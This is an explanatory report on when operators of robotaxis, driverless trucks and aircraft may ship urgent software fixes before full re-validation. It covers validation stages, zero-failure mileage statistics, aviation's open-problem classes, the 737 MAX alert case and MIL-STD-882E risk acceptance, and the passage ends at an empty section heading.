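# Urgent Software Fixes in Autonomous Systems: Accepting Risk Before Full Re-Validation

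## Urgent fixes and what full validation involves

An urgent fix, or hotfix, is a software change that a developer releases outside its normal schedule because it judges waiting too harmful. Makers of phone apps issue them all the time. The decision is harder for robotaxis, driverless trucks and aircraft, because the software steers a heavy machine among people, and a hasty repair can injure someone the original fault would not have harmed. Typically, engineers have found a dangerous fault while the fleet is on the road with passengers aboard. A fix exists, or soon will, but putting it through every check the company normally requires will take days or weeks.

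In the meantime, the operator has four options. It can keep operating with the known fault. It can restrict operation by keeping vehicles off certain roads, out of certain weather or off the street altogether. It can roll vehicles back to an earlier software version. Or it can ship the fix early, with some of the checks still undone. Restricting operation leaves riders without a car. Rolling back helps only if the older version lacks the fault, and it also removes every other fix made since.

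Operators can combine these actions, and it often makes sense to. A company might bar its cars from freeways immediately, send the partly tested fix to a few of them the next day and keep the old version ready in case the fix causes problems. Restricting the fleet can be very quick. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo keeps engineers on call around the clock who can stop all or part of the fleet. A developer with that ability rarely has to choose only between leaving a known fault in place and releasing an untested fix.

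### One fault, eight terms

Suppose a robotaxi drives past a road worker holding up a stop sign. That is an *anomaly*, an observed departure from specified or expected behaviour, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Engineers study the recording and find that the perception software mistook the tilted sign for an advertisement. This is the *fault*, the defect that produced the behaviour. A fault in this sense need not be a breakdown, because software can run exactly as written and still do the wrong thing. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), a literature review on speed and safety in automated driving, describes a robotaxi accident that severely injured a pedestrian. According to the investigation report, the cause was neither a hardware nor a software failure.

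If the company retrains the perception software and sends it out on Thursday instead of with next month's release, that is an *urgent fix*. Suppose the retrained software brakes hard for a picture of a stop sign on the back of a bus, which the old version correctly ignored. The fix has caused a *regression*, a fault or loss of performance that a change introduces into previously working software.

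Engineers often refer to *verification* and *validation* together as "V&V". Webb and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets a specific requirement. Here the requirement might be that the car stops at least two metres short of the worker, and the engineers check that it does so in every test case. Validation determines whether the verified system serves its intended purpose. A car might pass all those tests but stay stopped at real roadworks after the worker lowers the sign and waves it on, because nobody wrote a requirement about waving.

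The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the developer has designed the system. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company's trucks could not yet handle icy roads, so it did not send them out in those conditions. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its safety case for driverless trucks running between Dallas and Houston, Aurora started from the claim that the trucks are acceptably safe on public roads and broke this into smaller claims until each was narrow enough for a team to support with test results or documents.

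An urgent fix also differs from a routine patch in its timing and usually in its contents. Waymo (2023) described its software updates as coming out regularly, each after rigorous testing. A routine release bundles many improvements. The *April 6, 2023 Release Notes* (2023) from Cruise, a now-closed robotaxi company, list better tracking of bicycles (by up to 30%), better detection of open vehicle doors (by 49%) and several other changes. An urgent fix should contain as little as possible, so that engineers know where to look if something goes wrong. Rohde (2020), in *Continuous Integration as Mandatory Puzzle Piece for the Success of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers it mandatory to keep a frozen, stable branch of the code for this purpose. Without one, the fix goes out with whatever unfinished features the engineers are working on.

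Release timing doesn't always show whether a fix is urgent, though. Kodiak, a driverless trucking company, releases and deploys software about 30 times a day across its fleet, according to a talk summary from MLOps Community. With releases that frequent, an urgent fix can hardly be off schedule, and in practice it differs from other releases in the checks it skips.

A configuration or map change alters the data or settings that the driving code reads, but not the code itself. When one of Aurora's trucks meets an unexpected lane closure, the company can update its map and share the update with every other truck. It can also restrict routes by road speed, road type or kind of traffic signal. Such changes can serve as interim measures. For example, routing the cars around the roadworks keeps them from meeting the worker with the sign. These changes should still be tested. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern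 for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) cites the crash of an A400M transport aircraft caused by corrupted calibration parameters.

### The normal release

Full re-validation means repeating every check that the developer's own process requires before a new version may go into use. These checks vary by company. Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, tests a driverless release across 40 validation categories before clearing it for public roads, while Waymo uses 12 acceptance criteria. Companies run their checks in broadly the same order, from those that take the fewest resources to those that take the most.

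A change first goes through code review, in which a second engineer reads it. The reviewer can catch logic errors and can notice that the author has misunderstood the problem, which no automatic test will do. The change then goes through unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code, and integration tests, which exercise pieces together. In an example from Aurora's *Virtual Testing* (2020), a unit test shows whether a method calculates velocity correctly, and an integration test shows whether the method works with the rest of the system. At Aurora, new code must pass all the relevant tests before it joins the main codebase.

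Engineers then test the software in simulation. In log replay, they feed recorded sensor data to the new version and compare its output with what happened. At Aurora, for instance, specialists label a recorded cyclist with the correct category and speed, and each new perception version has to match the labels. Replay tends to expose regressions in perception, but if the new version drives differently from the old one, the other cars in the recording cannot react to it. Waymo therefore models what the other road users would have done. It also creates emergency scenarios, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company tests its software against surprising actions by other road users.

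Closed-course testing runs the software in a real vehicle, with real sensors, on a private track. Nuro uses its Las Vegas track to check new behaviours and model improvements before they reach public testing. Track testing exposes problems that a simulator may miss, such as a car that brakes less sharply than it did in simulation. It also allows tests that would be unacceptable on a public street. Aurora has people lie across the lane in various positions, which it had never recorded on public roads. According to Aurora's *Safe by Design*, every vehicle configuration goes through a track evaluation before supervised driving in traffic.

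On public roads, a trained operator sits in the vehicle and takes over when necessary. Engineers then simulate the seconds after each takeover to find out whether the vehicle would have crashed without it. Webb and colleagues rate the credibility of this method very highly because the software being tested drives nearly all of the time. Supervised driving is slow and expensive, but it also shows developers how real people respond to the car and exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to simulate.

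Senior staff then review the evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage at Waymo. The review includes predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. It also compares the candidate's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases to find regressions. The outcome is rarely a plain yes or no, because Waymo's Safety Board also decides where the new version may drive, how many miles the fleet may cover with it and how quickly the rollout proceeds. In the staged release that follows, a small part of the fleet gets the update first, and engineers watch whether it performs as predicted.

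Developers publish little about how long all this takes, and most of what they publish is about the automated steps. Aurora ran millions of virtual tests a day in 2020 and could turn most notable road events into new tests within days. Rohde argued in the same year that a good automated pipeline, even one that tests the fully integrated system, can return results in hours instead of weeks. A capable company might therefore have simulation results for a fix to the stop-sign fault by the next morning, but it would still have to complete the track tests, road tests and review.

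Whether a small fix has to go through the whole sequence depends on company policy and the standard in use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) commits the company to applying the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates that it used to establish the system's initial readiness. Nuro's wording allows more discretion, with changes after clearance going through strict control, risk assessment and further verification and validation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, prescribes no fixed number of test miles. UL (2023) explains that the safety case must instead argue that the mix of analysis, simulation, track and road testing is good enough, both for the first vehicle and for each software update.

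### Why the evidence is slow to rebuild

Part of the delay is clerical. Aurora's safety case for driving without an operator contained almost 500 claims, according to Aurora (2022), and teams from across the company had to produce evidence for them. A software change can affect many of those claims at once. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that building and maintaining such arguments by hand is slow and invites inconsistencies, especially when the system changes quickly. Outside review takes even longer. The safety firm Edge Case needed three months to audit Aurora's safety case, according to a Business Wire press release (2026). More staff and better tools would shorten both the internal work and the audit.

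They would do much less about the other part, which is statistical. Suppose an event has a 1/N chance of happening in any given mile. The chance of driving n miles without seeing it is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−n/N) when N is large. To be 95% confident that the event is rarer than this, a tester needs an event-free run long enough that a car with the rate 1/N would complete it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−n/N) equal to 0.05 gives n = N × ln 20, or almost exactly 3N. The zero-failure rule is therefore that showing with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than one in N miles takes about 3N miles of driving without one.

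*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, is the best-known application to self-driving cars. It found that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to match the record of human drivers in the United States, who at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The first row below comes from the study, and the other two are calculated from its formula and its figures for human drivers.

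| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles for 95% confidence | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 26 days |

These are lower bounds because they assume that no events occur. If one does, the requirement rises from 3N to about 4.7N. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit.

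By the same arithmetic, checking the repair itself takes far fewer miles. If the stop-sign fault showed up once in 10,000 miles, 30,000 clean miles would be enough to show that it had become rarer than that, and 100 cars would cover them in half a day. Simulation focused on roadworks would be faster still. A developer can therefore find out quickly whether a fix has cured a common fault, but it takes years to rule out that the fix has added a rare and deadly one. A fleet of 2,000 cars at the same pace would cut that to about seven and a half months, but a fleet of that size is very likely carrying the public, so the version under test would already be in service.

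Strictly, miles driven before a fix do not count towards validating the fixed version. The calculation holds only if the chance of the event stays the same from the first mile to the last, and a software change may alter that chance, sometimes in situations unrelated to the fault. Koopman and colleagues therefore reject credit for field experience from before the last change that could affect safety-relevant behaviour. A developer relying on road testing alone to show that its fixes have introduced no new faults would have to restart the mileage count after every fix.

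Taken literally, that rule would also block every routine release. A company that updated its software monthly and tested each version with Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would collect about 1.8 million miles per version, less than 1% of the miles needed to test it against the death rate. Koopman and colleagues also allow for combining road miles with rigorous engineering analysis, which is roughly what Waymo does. Favarò and colleagues report that the company uses data from previously approved versions where it remains relevant to the new version's behaviour, and that how much it relies on each kind of data may depend on how much has changed.

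Miles driven before the change still count as evidence to the extent that someone can show the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. This may be easy for a corrected speed limit in a single map tile. It is harder for a retrained perception model, because retraining adjusts many internal values at once and engineers cannot tell from those values which objects the car will now detect differently. A model retrained to fix stop-sign detection may therefore need new evidence about how it detects bicycles.

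## Known defects left unfixed: classifying and recording them

Developers of complex systems almost always release them with known faults. Testing reveals new problems until the day of release, and every repair changes the software, so developers have to repeat some of the tests. Waiting until every known fault is fixed could therefore delay release indefinitely.

Aviation regulators use the term *open problem report* for a problem that has not been closed when they approve a product. In *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts a problem as closed only after a formal review confirms that the solution works. A fault that engineers have repaired and tested therefore stays open until that review.

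Leaving a fault alone can also be the safer choice. Suppose a robotaxi's passenger screen shows the wrong street name for the last block of a trip, and the same program tells passengers when they can safely open the door. Correcting the name would spare a few people some confusion, but a mistake in the correction could lead a passenger to step out into traffic. It is more sensible to wait for the next routine release, when the whole program will go through its normal tests.

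This argument works only if someone has properly assessed the worst the fault could do. Engineers can decide too early that a fault is too small to fix.

### Four ways to deal with a known fault

An operator can repair a fault now with an urgent fix, or later in a named release that goes through full re-validation. It can also leave the software as it is and handle the fault by procedure, for example by routing cars around roadworks. Or it can accept the fault indefinitely and plan no repair, as it might for a car that slows down slightly too early for plastic bags.

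On the road, a fault awaiting repair behaves the same way as one that nobody intends to repair. Only a planned repair date in a database distinguishes them, and these dates slip. If a team moves a repair from the March release to June and then to September, it has accepted the fault for an extra six months without anyone deciding to. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn against the related habit of setting low quality goals at the start because developers expect later updates to fix the bugs.

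A procedure that works around a defect can also hide it. The FAA counts a fully mitigated problem as resolved, just like a corrected one, so staff can close the report while the defect is still in the code. If cars avoid a road because of a defect and a route planner reopens that road a year later, people may have forgotten why it was closed to them.

A restriction also needs its own safety argument. UL gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose operational design domain excludes snow. Its developer still has to show that the vehicle can end a trip safely when unforecast snow falls, and that stops in its lane will be rare enough to keep the added risk acceptable.

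### How aviation classifies open problems

Aviation regulators classify a problem by what it could do to the aircraft, and the class determines how freely the developer can leave it unfixed. The FAA's guidance has four main classes, shown here with invented robotaxi equivalents.

| Class | What belongs in it | Robotaxi equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A problem that could lead to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | The car misreads a road worker's stop sign |
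| Functional | Any other problem that affects, or could affect, how something works | The screen shows the wrong street name |
| Process | A departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function | An engineer reviewed the code but used the wrong form |
| Life-cycle data | A flaw in a development record, with no lapse in the process behind it | A design document has a typing error |

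A Major failure noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and Hazardous and Catastrophic failures are more severe. The applicant must resolve a Significant problem before approval unless a mitigation or other justification makes its safety effect acceptable. An approved aircraft can therefore have a known problem that could contribute to an accident, if the applicant has explained why the risk is tolerable.

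The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with the FAA on the text and uses the same classes. Its *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) explains that the older scheme's numbered types overlapped, and that one of them depended on whether a departure from plans was "significant", which people could interpret differently. Each problem now gets a single class, the highest that applies. An engineer can therefore file a missing requirement under Life-cycle data only after ruling out the other three classes.

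For urgent fixes, the most useful part of EASA's guidance concerns unfinished testing. If a lapse in the process leaves a requirement only partly verified, EASA does not allow the problem to be classed as Process, because nobody knows yet whether the gap affects safety or function. The problem counts as Significant or Functional instead, which puts more pressure on the team to finish the check. A robotaxi developer could apply the same logic to an urgent fix and log every deferred test as an open problem with a possible safety effect. The list might be long, but it would show what the company had not yet checked.

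Suppliers also may not know how serious a fault will be once a customer installs their equipment. In EASA's example, loss of thrust counts as a Minor effect for an engine but may be much worse for the aircraft. Unless the engine manufacturer can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no more than Minor, it has to classify the fault as Significant.

Under a similar rule, a team can count a mitigation that someone else controls only after checking with them. For example, a robotaxi company's perception team would have to ask remote staff whether they could step in when a fault occurred before it could call the fault harmless on that basis.

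According to EASA, a review board would typically assess problems in the top three classes, while ordinary peer review may be enough for Life-cycle data problems. Neither agency's guidance is mandatory, but EASA must approve any alternative method and expects it to provide an equivalent level of safety.

### Medical devices and autonomous products

Medical device makers follow a similar practice under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software. They document the anomalies that remain at release and evaluate whether any contributes to an unacceptable risk.

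The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wants to see the list of unfixed defects. Its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) includes a section on unresolved software anomalies. In an earlier draft, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the agency wanted test reports to show that developers had "acceptably deferred" such anomalies "based on a risk assessment for the candidate release version". Tying the assessment to a version makes sense because an anomaly that was harmless in one release may matter in the next, once the software around it has changed.

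UL 4600 gives developers more latitude than aviation's rule, which requires a separate justification for each Significant problem. The standard covers potential software defects but not how much risk society should accept. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that "acceptable" in the standard refers to the vehicle's overall risk, which the developer sets and defends in its safety case. A developer can therefore leave a known defect unfixed if it can argue convincingly that the vehicle as a whole remains safe enough.

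*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) cites clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600, which makes mitigating the risks of software updates mandatory. As part of the change impact analysis, developers must also consider whether their monitoring needs to change. This matters for an urgent fix because a monitor set up to catch the old fault may not detect a new one.

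Koopman and Wagner accept that developers will have to deploy self-driving cars without conclusive proof of safety, since collecting full road evidence before every update would probably be too expensive. In return, they want as much testing as is practicable, sound engineering and a firm commitment to monitor the fleet and correct problems. They tolerate uncertainty about faults nobody has found, but are much stricter about known danger. They reject deploying a car that the developer suspects is unacceptably unsafe and waiting for fatal crashes before acting.

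The free copy of UL 4600 may be out of date. UL (2019) released a voting draft that is almost identical to the first edition, but the second edition changed the requirements for safety cases and for faults, hazards and risks, according to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022). A third version followed in March 2023. A company that used the 2019 draft to write its policy on unfixed defects would be relying on superseded text in the chapters most relevant to that policy.

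### What a record should contain

The FAA's summary report covers much of what a record needs. It identifies the affected component and describes the problem in terms the people affected can understand. It gives the conditions in which the problem occurs, its class, any links to other open problems, and any mitigations and operating restrictions. It has no field for an expiry date or for an event that would reopen the decision. That is understandable in a document that supports a single approval, but a robotaxi fleet may change its software every few weeks.

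Other fields offer ways to fill the gap. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the FDA's guidance for higher-risk software has asked manufacturers to give any plans or timeframes for correcting each anomaly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on walking robots, recommends recording in advance what will prompt a reassessment. It also recommends reviewing accepted risks after incidents, major software updates, changes of mission and moves to new environments.

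Ordinary bug trackers are a poor substitute for a dedicated record of unfixed defects. Piechottka's *Template: Bug Fixes Documentation List* (2024), a free template for companies following IEC 62304, has fields for the corrective action, the completed test and the release date of the updated software. It works well for fixed bugs but has no place to explain why the team left a bug unfixed.

The record below is invented. It concerns a robotaxi fleet in a city with plenty of trees and cyclists, and it borrows aviation's classes.

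| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | At drop-offs, the car sometimes stops up to 60 cm too far from the kerb, with its rear corner in the cycle lane |
| Triggering conditions | Wet leaves over the kerb, after dark |
| Worst credible effect | A cyclist swerves around the car into traffic and dies |
| Class | Significant |
| Frequency | 14 cases in 210,000 drop-offs over six weeks, or one in 15,000. No collisions; one cyclist braked hard |
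| Affected versions | 8.2 to 8.4. Version 8.1 lacks the fault but turns left less safely |
| Mitigation | A map change moves drop-offs away from 60 tree-lined kerbs, where 12 of the 14 cases occurred |
| Disposition | Mitigate by procedure now; fix in version 8.6 after full re-validation |
| Rationale | The repair changes kerb detection, which the car uses whenever it pulls over. An error there could affect every trip |
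| Related anomalies | A-388: in rain, the car is slow to detect unlit cyclists approaching from behind |
| Owner | M. Okafor, head of pick-up and drop-off |
| Expiry date | 15 January, even if version 8.6 is late |
| Reopens if | A car touches a cyclist; two more cyclists brake hard; the service enters a new city; kerb detection changes; the fleet grows by a quarter |

The worst credible effect is a death, even though nobody has been hurt. This field should describe the worst harm that could plausibly follow, and the fleet's luck so far is no reason to record a lesser one. Favarò and colleagues describe a similar approach at Waymo, where safety analysts combine the probability of each unmitigated cause with its worst plausible severity.

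The record should give the number of drop-offs alongside the number of cases, since 14 cases would mean something quite different in 500 drop-offs. The reopening conditions should include fleet size because, if the fleet doubles and nothing else changes, the fault will endanger cyclists twice as often.

The owner should be a named person, because a named person cannot assume that a colleague is watching the date. The owner does not necessarily have the authority to accept the risk.

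### The missing alert on the 737 MAX

In 2017, Boeing's engineers had to decide what to do about a cockpit alert on the 737 MAX that did not work. The aircraft has two vanes that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An "AOA Disagree" message is supposed to appear on the pilots' displays when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had specified the alert as standard equipment, but the display software mistakenly linked it to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the alert never appeared in aircraft without the gauge. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that about 80% of the fleet lacked the gauge.

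Boeing engineers found the error behind the missing alert a few months after the first 737 MAX deliveries. Reviewers decided that the missing alert did not adversely affect the aircraft's safety or operation. They left the repair for a later display update, which the House committee found Boeing had planned for 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people.

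Boeing defended the decision in a public statement in May 2019, arguing that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and attitude, that the alert provided only supplementary information, and that its reviewers had followed the standard process. A safety review board the company convened in December 2018 had reached the same conclusion.

This defence is partly convincing. The FAA's review board rated the problem low risk in November 2018. The alert would have shown the Lion Air pilots that their sensors disagreed, but not how to stop MCAS, the automatic function that was pushing the nose down.

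But the reviewers had concentrated on what pilots needed in flight, and the alert was also useful to mechanics. Shortly before the crash, mechanics had fitted a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft flew once with these bad readings before the accident flight. Afterwards, the crew reported other warnings but not this alert, because it had never appeared. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because the alert would have helped mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

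The reviewers' question also did not cover whether the aircraft matched its approved design. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that safety regulations had not required the alert. But once Boeing included it in the approved design, it had to work on every 737 MAX the company built.

The FAA's present guidance would have helped in some ways. The alert did not work, so the fault would have been classed as at least Functional. If it had still been open when Boeing next sought approval for a change, the company would have had to record why the safety effect was Minor or less and give those affected a description they could understand. But the class might have been no higher, because it depends on the same judgement about what the alert was for, and the FAA would have received the summary only if it had asked for it.

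Deferring the repair was arguably defensible in 2017. Not telling airlines about the defect was much harder to defend, because a notice would have taken little effort and required no change to the software. The December 2018 review is also troubling because, even after a crash had given Boeing good reason to look again, the board considered essentially the same question and gave the same answer. Recording the conditions for reopening a decision is of little use unless the new reviewers also ask what the earlier ones left out.

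### Faults that combine

Most safety processes deal with faults one at a time. Koopman and Widen describe how carmakers usually apply ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in road vehicles. The carmakers identify hazards, analyse the risk of each and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to examine how unrelated hazards interact or to calculate the risk of the whole vehicle.

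Accepted faults can add up to a large risk even if each one looks negligible next to the human death rate. If a system had fifty accepted faults, each likely to cause one death in 5 billion miles, together they would cause one death per 100 million miles. That is close to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, and it doesn't include faults nobody has found.

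UL 4600 addresses this through an assessment of the vehicle's overall risk. Koopman and Widen point to a "highly recommended" item in the standard that calls for developers to add up the risks. Doing so is worthwhile even with rough numbers, because each newly accepted risk then counts against a limited total.

Adding up the risks of individual faults misses the danger when faults make each other worse. In the invented record, the car sometimes stops with its rear corner in the cycle lane. Because of anomaly A-388, it is also slow to detect unlit cyclists coming from behind in the rain. On a wet night, a passenger could open the door into the path of a cyclist the car has not yet detected. Neither record describes that accident, so the sum of their risks would not include it.

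Something similar happened in a crash that Koopman and Widen describe. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked but struck her. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. The combination was terrible, even though pulling over after a collision is often sensible and losing track of someone hidden beneath the car might look like a narrow perception problem.

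The FAA has applicants look for relationships between open problems and list any known relationships in each problem's record. Comparing every pair quickly becomes unmanageable, since 200 open anomalies make 19,900 pairs. A practical shortcut is to compare only anomalies that share a sensor, a function or a triggering condition. The 737 MAX case suggests extending the search to parts of the system that work as intended. The faulty alert mattered more because MCAS relied on the same sensors, and MCAS was an approved function with no open problem report to compare.

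Favarò and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet add up every source of risk in a system as complex as a robotaxi. Waymo's release review instead weighs several kinds of evidence together, which should catch some combinations of defects that reviewing each record separately would miss. The company also analyses the risk of every requirement that has not passed verification and tracks those it rates above "Very Low". This threshold keeps the list manageable, but it could exclude two "Very Low" items that pose a greater risk in combination.

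### When nothing bad happens

A fault that has caused no harm for months starts to look harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. Hot gas was damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers investigated, found reasons to consider the risk acceptable and approved the next launch. When the shuttle returned safely, they treated the damage as normal and later accepted more of it. In January 1986 a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

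Vaughan found that the engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. A company can make the same mistake even with a complete set of signed acceptance records.

A clean history may prove little. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew. By the zero-failure rule, those flights show with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about one in eight per flight. The invented robotaxi fleet has completed 210,000 drop-offs without this fault causing a collision. The same rule shows only that such collisions are rarer than one in 70,000 drop-offs. At 5,000 drop-offs a day, the fleet could still have one every two weeks.

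Koopman and Widen recount that San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had harmed a person. But blocking a fire engine is dangerous even if the fire turns out to be small, so robotaxi operators would be wrong to take the lack of proven harm as evidence that the behaviour was tolerable.

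Koopman and Wagner propose investigating near misses instead of waiting for injuries. Near misses should be much more common than crashes, so engineers can learn from them sooner. UL 4600 applies this idea through *safety performance indicators*, measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu and colleagues explain that crossing the threshold means the claim no longer holds. The hard-braking limit in the invented record is one such threshold. Because the company chose it before the events occurred, the events are harder to explain away.

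The response depends on how much the risk has risen. Ratiu and colleagues list options ranging from driving more slowly to keeping vehicles out of an area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They also acknowledge that the indicators may miss a problem or give too little warning. As one check, they propose looking for serious incidents that occurred while no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. Such incidents would show that the company was measuring the wrong things.

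An expiry date helps by making someone decide again whether to accept the defect. Renewal can easily become a formality, especially if the main argument for it is that the defect was accepted before. One safeguard is to have the owner defend each renewal as though the defect were new, using current figures for frequency and fleet size.

A reviewer from outside the team is also more likely to question what the team now regards as normal. Koopman (2022) notes in *The UL 4600 Guidebook* that the standard's second edition expanded the role of independent assessors to examining the technical substance of a safety case as well as its form. Assessors may still work for the developer, provided they are at arm's length from the team. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, developers do not have to publish any technical information from the safety case, so the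 public may never hear about an accepted fault unless it leads to an accident or a recall.

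## Who may accept the risk, and what regulators require

The owner of a defect record tracks the figures and the expiry date, but someone more senior usually has to decide whether the fleet may keep running. *Risk acceptance* is a recorded decision, by a person or body with the authority to make it, to operate despite a stated risk. If engineers know that their robotaxis misread stop signs and no one with authority has looked into it, the company has ignored the risk, even if the fault has been in its database for a year.

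Tolerating a risk temporarily is narrower than accepting it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, says that people tolerate a risk when they put up with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will keep it under review. A company that runs its cars with the stop-sign fault until the end of the month is tolerating the risk only if somebody is working on the repair. Acceptance can be open-ended, though in an emergency it shouldn't be.

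A company can also transfer a risk. Insurance moves the financial cost of a crash to an insurer, but it does not make a pedestrian's injury less severe. Sometimes the danger itself shifts to other people. Koopman and Widen point out that a robotaxi that stops in a situation it cannot handle may lower its own chance of crashing while delaying an emergency vehicle, so an operator that counts only its own crashes would record this as an improvement.

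### How the US military assigns the decision

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, is unusually explicit about how to rate risks for acceptance. The current version dates from 2012, with changes made in September 2023, according to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a page on the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes. Analysts first choose a severity category for the accident a hazard could cause. Catastrophic covers a death or permanent total disability. Critical covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. Marginal covers an accident that makes someone miss at least a day of work, and Negligible covers anything less serious. Each category also has limits for financial loss and environmental damage.

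The analysts then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of one item, such as a vehicle. The table shows the matrix as NDIA, a defence industry association, reproduced it in a slide presentation. The numerical ranges are examples from the standard's appendix.

| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
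| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The matrix gives only the risk level, and a separate Department of Defense instruction names the officials who may accept it. A programme manager may accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs purchasing for a whole service such as the Army. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree beforehand, under a clause quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. Programme managers can therefore accept a risk of death on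 their own authority only if it is rated Improbable.

According to NDIA's slides, in March 2007 the Department began to require that a risk be accepted before people or equipment were exposed to the hazard. The standard's previous edition had dealt with the risk that remained after engineers had used or exhausted every mitigation. Under the newer policy, a developer that wanted to try a partly tested fix on ten cars in traffic would need a signature before the first car left the depot. It is too late to do this for a fault already on the road. The standard instead requires officials to accept the revised risk when accident reports or other field data show that it is higher or lower than they had thought.

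### The cycle-lane fault in the matrix

The invented robotaxi sometimes stops with its rear corner in the cycle lane. The worst credible effect is a cyclist's death, so the severity is Catastrophic. The matrix also uses the probability of that death, but the company has measured only the rate of bad stops, which is one in 15,000 drop-offs. A car that makes 20 drop-offs a day for five years will make 36,500 in its life, including about 2.4 bad stops. If analysts guess that one bad stop in 1,000 kills a cyclist, the chance of a death is about 0.0024 per car, or 1 in 400. This is Occasional, which makes the risk High. In the military, only the acquisition executive could accept it.

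The company's interim map change leaves the driving code alone and moves drop-offs away from the kerbs where 12 of the 14 cases occurred. If bad stops continue at the same rate at the other kerbs, the chance per car falls to a seventh of what it was, or about 1 in 2,900. The probability is then Remote and the risk Serious, so a programme executive officer could accept it instead of someone a rank higher.

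But the result depends heavily on the guess of one death in 1,000 bad stops. Nobody has seen a collision, so that figure could easily be ten times too high, in which case the risk was only Serious to begin with. If the analysts count only the two months until the repair, instead of the car's whole life, the chance drops to 1 in 12,500 and the risk is again Serious without any map change. A manager who doesn't want to take the risk to the acquisition executive can therefore easily choose assumptions that make it Serious.

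The standard partly limits this discretion. Nobody may alter the definitions or the matrix without formal approval, and the U.S. Air Force (2014) let its programme offices add only numerical definitions of probability that fitted the existing wording. These rules stop a manager from redrawing the matrix but not from making an optimistic estimate.

MIL-STD-882E also has a rule that covers deferred software tests. Analysts rate software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do. Software that steers a car with nobody able to step in gets the highest rating because its failure could kill. For that rating, the standard requires analysis of the requirements, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. If the team leaves any of this incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then has to pay for the missing work or prepare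 a case for accepting a High risk. If the team wants to skip a required test on an urgent fix, the most senior authority must therefore decide whether to accept the risk, however confident the engineers are.

### Conditions for an emergency acceptance

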